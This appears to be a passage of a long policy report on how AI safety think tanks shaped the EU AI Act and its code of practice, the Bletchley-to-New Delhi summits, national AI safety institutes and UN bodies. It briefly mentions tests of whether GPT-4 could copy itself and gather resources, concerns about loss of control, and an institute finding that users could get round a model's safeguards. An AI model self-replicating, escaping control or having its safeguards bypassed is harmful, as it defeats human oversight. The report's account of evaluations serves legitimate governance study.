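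ChatGPT therefore cannot be the reason the Council dropped the exemption. The institute was one of several organisations pressing for the change and probably helped, but European companies that feared being held responsible for other firms' models also had reason to want it. New image generators had also made the subject harder to ignore. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* calls the question "hotly debated", and the models it names are GPT-3, DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

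### Parliament goes further, and companies object

Parliament had not settled its position when ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 it voted for duties on every developer of foundation models, including the models behind chatbots. Before release, developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. They would also have to register their models, and developers of generative AI would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

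Digital-rights groups wanted such duties as much as the safety groups did. Kak and Myers West (2023) joined researchers including Timnit Gebru in opposing an exemption in *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded*, which more than 50 people and organisations signed. Gebru had criticised the Future of Life Institute's pause letter weeks earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) lists research on foundation models and on who should be accountable along the supply chain, as well as 18 recommendations from early 2022. European Digital Rights and its allies focused mostly on other parts of the law, such as limits on facial recognition and a right to complain. They won some of these, with many exceptions for police and border authorities.

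Companies had been lobbying against the duties since before ChatGPT. In September 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, Time reported in June 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying in Brussels, published documents in February 2023 showing that Google and Microsoft also wanted to make the companies using general-purpose AI responsible, rather than its developers. After Parliament's vote, about 150 executives signed a letter asking for looser rules.

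Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Eighty-four were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The counts are strong evidence of unequal access, but they don't show what anyone said, and some of the companies may have wanted stricter duties for the developers whose models they used. The Council and Parliament both adopted duties that the largest developers had opposed.

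The safety groups answered the industry's main argument. Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued in *FLI Position Paper* that the fate of AI development in Europe would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent, not on regulation.

### Three governments against the duties

By the autumn of 2023, several groups were proposing to concentrate the Act's duties on the most powerful models. The Future Society had suggested tiered rules that September. RCG, a Spanish-speaking research group on global catastrophic risks, wanted a separate category of "frontier models", defined at first by the computing power used in training. It cited work led by GovAI's Markus Anderljung on where to set that threshold. RCG expected tiered rules to ease concerns about burdening everyone else.

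In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, without penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising AI company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and held shares in it. Safety groups and digital-rights groups campaigned against the three governments' plan, and Parliament's negotiators rejected it.

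The institutions reached a deal on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose AI models would have to document them, give information to companies building on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

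A common rule of thumb helps estimate whether a model reaches this threshold. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the data would put it well over. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

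RCG got its computing threshold, and the strictest duties cover the most powerful open models, as it had demanded. But the new AI Office is part of the Commission, not the independent supervisory body RCG wanted. The threshold is weak evidence of RCG's influence, because Biden's executive order, issued less than six weeks earlier, also had one, and the EU's negotiators surely knew about it.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises the concept of systemic risk for writing uncertainty about general-purpose AI models into the law instead of resolving it. That vagueness probably helped the negotiators agree, but it left much to be decided later.

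### Where "self-replicating" came from

The safety groups' vocabulary shows most clearly in the Act's preamble, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and "self-replicating" models among possible systemic risks. Few people outside the AI safety field used such language in 2021.

The second phrase can be traced back through the G7's code of conduct of October 2023, which has almost the same words. "Self-replicate" had already appeared that July in the promises that leading AI companies made to the White House. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI had let ARC Evals, the safety group that later became METR, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

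Nobody has published a record of who carried the phrase from one document to the next. AI companies had their own safety researchers, who might have suggested it to the White House. But safety researchers, inside or outside the companies, almost certainly introduced the idea, which then reached EU law through two non-binding texts. The preamble creates no duties itself, but it guides the people who interpret them.

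### Writing the code of practice

The Act left the practical details to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. From the autumn of 2024, independent experts drafted it in four working groups, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risks. The vice-chairs included Anderljung and Daniel Privitera, who runs KIRA, a think tank in Berlin. They had far more influence than Tallinn did as one of 52 experts, because they were drafting a text that companies would use.

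In the final version of July 2025, companies whose models pose systemic risk must always assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. This is close to the outside assessment that the Future of Life Institute had failed to get into the Act, although the evaluators cannot block a release.

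Industry also had privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that model developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. Digital-rights groups complained that the drafters had demoted discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. The final code requires companies to consider such threats when identifying risks, but not always to treat them as systemic. Safety groups and digital-rights groups had been on the same side in 2023, but the safety groups got more of what they wanted from the code.

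OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### How the groups do on the four tests

The groups pass the test of *access* weakly in 2018 and very clearly in 2024, when two think tank staff and a leading safety researcher helped run the drafting of the code.

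The evidence on uptake is mixed. The matching definition from 2022 probably originated with the Council, but the language about self-replication and loss of control very likely came from safety researchers.

*Preference attainment* depends on the starting point. The Future of Life Institute gained a great deal relative to Slovenia's exemption, but it lost ground relative to Parliament's June 2023 position, because the final Act requires much less of developers below the systemic-risk threshold.

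No one has shown that the Act or its code of practice would have been different without the safety groups. The Act would probably still have covered general-purpose AI, since digital-rights groups, small companies and members of Parliament had their own reasons to want it. The safety groups probably made the most difference to the inclusion of loss of control among the four dangers in the code, because their allies seem less likely to have put it there. They would hardly have had the opportunity without ChatGPT, which turned an obscure question about software suppliers into one that ministers argued over.

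### Was the Act a bad ally?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at KIRA, doubts that the result justified the political damage. He supports rules for general-purpose AI, but the Act also contains many concessions to other civil society groups, and industry and right-wing parties dislike those concessions. He argues that when safety advocates tried to save the whole bill in late 2023, they joined that coalition and came to look like people who want to slow technology down. He thinks the Act used up political goodwill and left the French government determined to obstruct safety efforts. More broadly, he argues that safety groups pressed for binding rules too soon.

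Leicht is probably right that the association will last, since few politicians remember who lobbied for which article. But the Commission, not the safety groups, chose to regulate AI through one broad law. It proposed that law in 2021 and was unlikely to propose a second one for a few frontier models. France, Germany and Italy also objected specifically to the rules for foundation models, the part the safety groups cared about most. A separate bill with only those rules would have faced opposition from the same three governments, and fewer digital-rights groups would have defended it. Leicht concedes that waiting makes less sense if dangerous AI could arrive without much warning.

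### What survived the Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose AI have also lasted better than much of the rest of the law. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, although a month earlier the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, had asked the EU to postpone them and the duties for high-risk systems by two years.

They got only the second. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's technology laws. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed for these requirements were late, while developers of general-purpose AI already had their code of practice. The late standards gave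 the Commission a practical reason for the delay as well as a political one.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

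## What did the AI summits give them, and did it last?

Britain arranged the first AI Safety Summit in about five months, while the EU needed more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, and governments met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. They have since met in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).

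The summits gave AI safety groups a new way to influence governments because the host government makes most of the decisions. It picks the subject, invites the guests and steers the drafting of the declaration. No treaty body has to agree, and a country that dislikes the result can decline to sign. In 2023 a think tank could therefore gain a lot of influence by convincing a few people around one prime minister. But the next host has the same freedom and no obligation to the groups the last host invited.

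### A start-up inside the British government

In April 2023 British ministers set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and talked mostly about helping the country build and adopt its own AI models. By the summer the taskforce's purpose had changed. Its new chair, Ian Hogarth, was an investor who had just published an article called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He appealed for recruits by saying he had "£100m to spend on AI safety". Someone soon reposted the appeal on a forum for effective altruists, under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*.

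When Hogarth arrived, his department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, a doctoral student who had paused his studies to join. Eleven weeks later, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. Some members had worked at the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research or Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after leaving OpenAI. ARC's testing team, later called METR, agreed to help assess dangerous capabilities before the summit. The Center for AI Safety and Jeff Alstott's team at RAND also became partners.

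People who had warned governments about frontier AI were now designing a government's tests for it. Three of the seven original advisers, though, were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and one partner was a commercial cybersecurity firm.

The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, objected to some of these appointments in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023). It reported that when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director. It also reported that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the taskforce's work, had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism. The article does not separate research grants from personal income.

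The Citizens also found ties to Google. Bengio's institute in Montreal had received several million dollars from the company. Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had co-founded an investment firm backed by two founders of DeepMind. So the article is better evidence that the government drew on a small, well-connected circle than that effective altruists ran the taskforce. Few people outside that circle knew how to test a frontier model in 2023. The taskforce promised to follow its department's normal rules on conflicts of interest, but the department did not respond when The Citizens asked what this meant.

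### Who got into Bletchley

Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to agree to meet regularly and to start planning an international agency for advanced AI. Other groups had narrower aims, such as outside testing of new models.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 46 universities, learned societies and civil society bodies, but no trade unions. The list includes the Future of Life Institute, GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Center for AI Safety, ARC and Open Philanthropy. It also includes groups that work mainly on present harms or digital rights, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Mozilla Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

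Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained to Sunak in an open letter that the event marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited", and thought the agenda favoured speculation about existential risk over people losing jobs or loans because of an algorithm (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). The signatories included the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and two organisations invited to the summit, AI Now and Mozilla.

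Clifford said the government kept the guest list short because the venue was small and the discussion had to stay focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He denied that inviting only the companies with the most powerful models would protect them from competitors, and said the aim was to scrutinise them. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government offered places to a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". This criterion favoured groups that had studied frontier AI for years.

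Everyone else could take part beforehand. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) lists 24 events, where people raised bias, deepfakes and jobs as well as frontier risks. But the government published the summary on the eve of the summit, when diplomats must have nearly finished the declaration. The letter's complaint about numbers is fair for unions but weak for digital-rights groups. Its complaint about the agenda is stronger, since AI Now was invited to a meeting about frontier AI and had little chance to change the subject.

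### What they signed

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Chambers reported in Technology Record. China signed alongside the United States. The signatories promised to study the risks together but accepted no binding limits.

The Bletchley Declaration uses some of the safety field's vocabulary. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* quotes its warning about "unintended control issues relating to alignment with human intent". The preamble to the EU's AI Act has almost the same words. EU negotiators reached their deal five weeks after the summit and very probably took the phrase from the declaration, even though it was not binding.

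The summit also produced a plan for governments to test models before release, an international review of the science, and two more meetings. The Future of Life Institute therefore got the follow-up summits it wanted, but not the agency. Sunak had ruled out quick legislation in a speech a week earlier, reproduced in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, so testing took the place of regulation for the time being. He agreed that companies should not mark "their own homework", but asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

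### Seoul and the missing thresholds

Many safety researchers thought Bletchley had not gone far enough. Just before the Seoul summit, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors wrote in *Science* that governments were still unprepared for rapid progress in AI. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told the Guardian in Seoul that technology companies had distracted the world from the risk of extinction.

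Britain and South Korea co-hosted the summit and kept safety on the agenda. Leaders met online, while ministers, companies and researchers met in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Each plan would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

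ARC's testing team had proposed such policies in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published the first one with ARC's advice. A month later the British government recommended a version called "responsible capability scaling", and in Seoul the companies adopted the core of it. The safety groups can claim much of the credit for the design, but companies may have accepted it because each would choose its own thresholds. About a dozen companies had published a plan by the Paris summit. PauseAI UK later accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge.

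Governments likewise promised to agree on shared thresholds for severe risks. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* expected them to confirm these thresholds in Paris and described this as a common deadline for all the institutes. The Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds.

### From a taskforce to a network

At Bletchley, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, and the United States announced its own. Japan followed in early 2024. At Seoul, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November with ten members. Some countries gave the job to an existing body rather than creating a new one.

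Their resources differed greatly. These are the figures that governments had announced by late 2024:

| Body | Funding | Can it enforce rules? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million at the start | No |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024–25 | No |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | No |
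| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million from 2022 | No |

People from the AI safety field continued to join the institutes. Christiano became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024. The British institute had 23 technical researchers by February that year, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). AISI's *Fourth progress report* names Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and then OpenAI, as the institute's chief technology officer. Shahar Avin, from CSER in Cambridge, helped run an £8.5 million programme of research grants announced during the Seoul summit, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*.

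The institutes depend on companies for access to models. In June 2023 Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to theirs. TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, a profile from that year, found it unclear whether the taskforce had secured that access. By November 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that users could get round its safeguards. Such a test can embarrass a company or help it fix a fault, but neither institute could have stopped the release.

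### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific review agreed at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Britain asked Bengio to chair it and provided the support staff. An interim version came out before Seoul and the full report in January 2025, shortly before Paris. About 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel (UK government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025; Rachovitsa, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*).

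The writers had to summarise evidence about what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks, without recommending policies. Governments could comment on drafts, but the independent experts decided the final text. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line. Bengio's writers therefore had more freedom, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike.

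Think-tank researchers wrote much of the report. Daniel Privitera of KIRA in Berlin was the lead writer of the 2025 edition, and was also helping to draft the EU's code of practice. The writing team included people from the Center for AI Safety and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, but also Deborah Raji, who had accused Open Philanthropy's network of steering Congress towards speculative harms.

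The report covered more than the Bletchley agenda. Rachovitsa sorts its subjects into malicious use, malfunctions (from bias to loss of control) and systemic risks such as job losses, market concentration and damage to the environment. Participants in Britain's pre-summit events had asked for a shared assessment of the evidence, so the idea did not come only from safety groups. The safety groups' contribution is easier to see in the report's attention to loss of control.

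### Paris changes the subject

France called its meeting the AI *Action* Summit and invited more than 1,000 people. The summit's five themes included jobs, culture, AI in the public interest, and "trust", which covered safety.

The Future Society and French partners helped to run the official consultation before the summit. More than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 experts and organisations replied. Many of the organisations wanted red lines for dangerous AI and ways to check whether companies had kept their earlier promises. The Future Society was well placed to present these requests to the organisers, who were free to ignore them. After the summit, The Future Society concluded that governments had done little about most of the consultation's priorities.

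About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement listed safety among the qualities AI should have, but included little about catastrophic risks. US Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech.

Rachovitsa treats the refusals as the moment when Britain's turn away from safety became visible. Britain's refusal is weaker evidence of that turn than it looks. The government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, and many safety researchers also thought the text was too weak. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, although ministers denied it. The American position is clearer from Vance's speech.

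The change began before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that France was already planning its summit by then and had opposed binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act. Kraus attributes France's change of mind largely to its ambitions for Mistral and to industry lobbying. The safety groups, which had benefited from Sunak's freedom as host, suffered in Paris when Emmanuel Macron had the same freedom.

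### New names in London and Washington

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI *Security* Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One of its new tasks was to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

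The British institute started a fund for alignment research in July 2025, so Rachovitsa goes too far in concluding that it and its American counterpart now work only on security. Bias and fairness, the concerns of the groups that had complained about Bletchley, lost the most in Britain. Work on biological weapons, hacking and loss of control continued. The American centre also kept testing for cyber and biological dangers, but officials told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which makes it harder to justify research on dangers that nobody has yet seen.

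The international network was also strained. The United States did not take part in the second and third joint testing exercises. Members at first rejected a British and American proposal to rename the network, and the director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". By December 2025 they had relented, dropping "safety" from the title and renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

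### New Delhi

India was the first developing country to host one of the summits, which it called the AI *Impact* Summit. The event was both a diplomatic meeting and an enormous trade fair. Safety groups got in easily, but they had to compete for attention with start-ups, farming projects and plans for cheaper computing. AI Safety Connect, run by Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who had been on the OECD's expert group in 2018–19, held its own events around the summit.

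The New Delhi declaration is mainly about access to AI, economic growth and skills, and treats safety as a matter for voluntary cooperation. It contains no red lines of the kind discussed at The Future Society's London roundtable two months earlier. Leading AI companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. Close to 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including Britain, China and the United States, though the American delegation told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI.

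Bengio's second report came out shortly before the meeting. The United States, which had supported the first edition, reportedly declined to back this one.

### A retreat, or a lasting gain?

Kraus argues that international forums have retreated from AI safety. He notes that the word "safety" does not appear in the AI statement that G7 leaders issued in June 2025, two years after they began work on a code of conduct for developers. He finds the same change at NATO and the Munich Security Conference. Joint testing and the scientific report survived, but he considers such examples "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls the earlier agreement on guardrails "superficial" and argues that concern about existential risk often drew attention away from enforcing existing laws.

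The opposing view is that declarations were never the main goal. *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a series of posts by an Open Philanthropy grant-maker, lists the institutes' network among the most concrete steps yet taken against the worst risks. He credits dozens of people who worked on such measures for years, mostly out of public view. His employer funded many of them, so he has a reason to rate the results highly.

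The British institute supports his view best. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, up from the one researcher Hogarth found two years earlier, and it put its annual budget at about £66 million. It has tested more than 30 models and still examines some of the most advanced ones before release. It also survived the change of government in July 2024, when Sunak's party lost power. The American centre is a weaker example. Congress approved $10 million for it in January 2026, no more than its predecessor had for 2024–25, although the models it has to test have become far more capable.

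Even in Britain the gain is not secure. Founders Pledge warned donors in 2026 that political support for the institute had weakened and that a government could dismantle it quickly. Founders Pledge was raising money for AI governance work at the time, and Andy Burnham's call for independent checks on developers suggests that the institute still has some political support. But Labour has not passed the binding rules it promised in 2024 for companies making the most powerful models, and without them companies can stop cooperating with the institute whenever they like. The institute also has no statute of its own, so ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament.

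## How have they worked with the United Nations?

AI safety think tanks have worked with the United Nations since 2015, at first on autonomous weapons and later on institutions for civilian AI. Subjects tend to stay on the UN's agenda because its 193 member states share control of it, whereas an AI summit can drop safety within a year if its host loses interest. But governments move slowly at the UN and often need everyone's agreement. By 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, much as some of the think tanks had wanted, though neither can require governments or companies to do anything.

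### Ways in

Consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council lets an outside organisation's staff enter UN buildings, attend many meetings and submit written statements, but not vote. A committee of 19 governments handles applications, and a hostile member can delay one for years by repeatedly asking questions.

Groups without this status can work with the UN in other ways. UN officials often invite written comments from anyone, and the Secretary-General appoints outsiders to expert panels. Think tanks also speak at side events, which diplomats can attend without committing their governments. In October 2015, Georgia's mission and a UN research institute held one in New York, where Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society, also advises groups to approach national delegations,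 since only governments negotiate.

Many delegations need outside help. A small country's mission may have one diplomat covering technology and several other subjects. A think tank that can explain how companies train a model, or what a draft clause would do, may influence what that diplomat says in negotiations, though such help leaves almost no public record.

### Killer robots in Geneva

The Future of Life Institute joined an existing campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human rights and disarmament groups, had been pressing for a ban since 2013. Diplomats began discussing the weapons in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers.

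In July 2015 the institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued that such weapons would be cheap to make and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed. The coalition already had lawyers and disarmament experts, and the letter added thousands of people who built the technology.

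Governments agreed in December 2016 to set up a formal group of experts. Its first meeting, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because several states had not paid their dues. That month 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the diplomats, regretting the delay and imploring them to find a way to protect everyone. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, organised the letter, and the institute published it. Newspapers reported it as a demand for a ban, although the founders had not explicitly asked for one. When the group met in November, Stuart Russell presented *Slaughterbots*, a short film the institute had made with him, at a side event. It shows swarms of tiny drones killing students and politicians.

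The campaigners got attention but no treaty. In 2019 governments accepted eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Tallberg and colleagues found that the negotiators had produced only a preliminary working definition of the weapons they were discussing. The Geneva talks need consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty eventually took the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India voting against.

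It is hard to credit the Future of Life Institute with much of this, because the talks came before its first letter and the coalition did most of the daily lobbying. The letters and the film probably helped make the subject well known.

### An idea that waited three years

In July 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. CSER sent the panel advice, warning that human-level AI could cause catastrophic damage, by accident or through deliberate misuse, if it did not share society's values. The paper *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019) also proposed arrangements under the UN to coordinate existing law on AI, forecast the technology's development and fill gaps in the rules.

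In its June 2019 report, the panel recommended that people be able to explain an AI system's decisions and be accountable for them, and that nobody delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. These recommendations were closer to the weapons campaign's position than to CSER's warning.

Guterres then asked small teams to follow up each recommendation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Enhancing multilateral engagement in the governance of AI*, the institute worked on AI with the governments of France and Finland, UNESCO, the UN's data laboratory and the office of one of Guterres's advisers. The group recommended an advisory body on AI with members from inside and outside government. Guterres included the idea in his June 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation.

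The institute took part in the discussions and one of its recommendations appeared in the official text, so the case meets the tests of access and uptake. But two governments and several UN offices made the same recommendation, and any of them could have suggested it first. The body's three purposes were to help more countries develop and use AI, to give them more say in global discussions and to support the UN's development goals. None of these concerned catastrophic risk, the institute's main worry.

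Guterres set up the body in October 2023, more than three years later and eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The institute had helped prepare a plan, but nobody carried it out until governments suddenly became more interested.

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, produced the first text on AI that nearly every country accepted. A group of 24 outside experts wrote a draft in 2020, governments negotiated it, and all 193 members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time.

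The governments agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not let it make life-and-death decisions. Most of the recommendation concerns human rights, data, the environment, gender, education and work. UNESCO also offers countries a method for assessing their readiness to govern AI. Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society has served on one of UNESCO's expert groups on AI ethics, but no published record connects him or any AI safety think tank with a particular clause. The clause on life-and-death decisions resembles what the weapons campaigners wanted, though by 2021 the idea was common in UN discussions.

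### Lessons for diplomats

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank founded in 2021, specialises in the UN. It first worked on global catastrophic risks in general, then narrowed its focus to AI in 2023. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes three briefings for missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, and live demonstrations of what AI systems can do. In 2025 the institute held workshops for people negotiating the scientific panel and the dialogue, and recommended how to design them. It also advises individual officials in private.

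This kind of inside influence suits the UN, where a delegate from a small country has as many votes as one from the United States. But the profile lists activities rather than results, and it doesn't name any country that changed its position. Diplomats can also learn enough from a course to disagree with the people who taught it.

The institute's requests to the UN are easier to check. In early 2023 governments were preparing the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that they would adopt in September 2024. In Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, its staff made four main recommendations:

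- scholarships for AI experts from poorer countries, and forecasters of AI progress within the UN
- an international forum for organisations that audit advanced AI, modelled on one at the International Atomic Energy Agency
- common ways of reporting AI incidents, and protection for whistleblowers
- safety standards that work across borders

The institute had looked for common ground in the submissions others had already sent, and argued that bias, misinformation and loss of human control have similar causes, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The Future of Life Institute brought together 41 people from 25 nonprofits, universities, companies and international organisations for a joint submission. When UN officials published a first draft of the Compact in April 2024, the Simon Institute replied with seven pages of comments, according to SebastianSchmidt's *Release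 of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (2024).

The final Compact promised training partnerships for developing countries and called on standards bodies to work together. It did not create an auditing forum or a system for reporting incidents. Its main institutional promises were a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which was among the institute's four recommendations in 2023. The ideas for both came from elsewhere, but the institute later supported them and so may have helped to shape them.

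### Thirty-nine advisers

The more direct source was the advisory body that Guterres had finally appointed in October 2023. One of its two chairs was a Google executive, and its 39 members included people from OpenAI and Microsoft. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute, was also a member, as was Virginia Dignum, who had opposed a section on long-term risks when both sat on the European Commission's expert group.

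The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended the panel and the dialogue, along with a fund for AI, a network for training and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. It did not recommend an international AI agency, although Kerry and colleagues point out that Guterres and OpenAI's founders had both called for one like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Tallinn's part is impossible to judge, because members served as individuals and the report represents a majority view that no member had to support in full.

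### An "IPCC for AI"

The scientific panel had a longer history. In December 2018 Miailhe called for an intergovernmental panel on AI in *AI & Global Governance*, published on the website of the UN's university (Miailhe, 2018). His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists summarise research for governments. France and Canada were already using the same model to plan what became the Global Partnership on AI, outside the UN.

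Ten months later, the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus developed a UN version. In *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn (2019) proposed a panel of scientists nominated by governments, with three main working groups, regular reports and decisions by qualified majority. They wanted it partly to monitor AI progress and improve forecasts, and noted that no institution tracked the growth of the world's computing power. Foraus is a generalist think tank, but all three took the prospect of human-level AI seriously.

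After ChatGPT's release, the idea spread beyond think tanks. In October 2023 Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for a similar panel in the *Financial Times*. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published a paper on how a UN assessment could fit with other scientific reviews. They warned that AI's effects are harder to measure than those of climate change and more closely tied to countries' strategic interests.

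By the time the Compact was adopted, so many people had asked for a scientific panel that nobody can claim to have caused its creation. The think tanks had a better chance of influencing the panel's design.

### What governments took out

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the panel and the dialogue from January to August 2025. Organisations could send written comments between 1 and 21 February. The United Nations' official timetable, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists twelve meetings of governments to discuss the text by mid-June. Outside groups had one consultation, on 18 February, and an information session on 2 April. After that, anyone not representing a government had to work through friendly delegates.

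The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised the ideas on the table in February. Comparing it and the first full draft, issued on 19 March, with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution of 26 August, shows what changed:

| Subject | February outline and March draft | Resolution, August 2025 |
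|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | Horizon scanning and early warnings | Neither |
| What to assess | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | Opportunities, risks and impacts |
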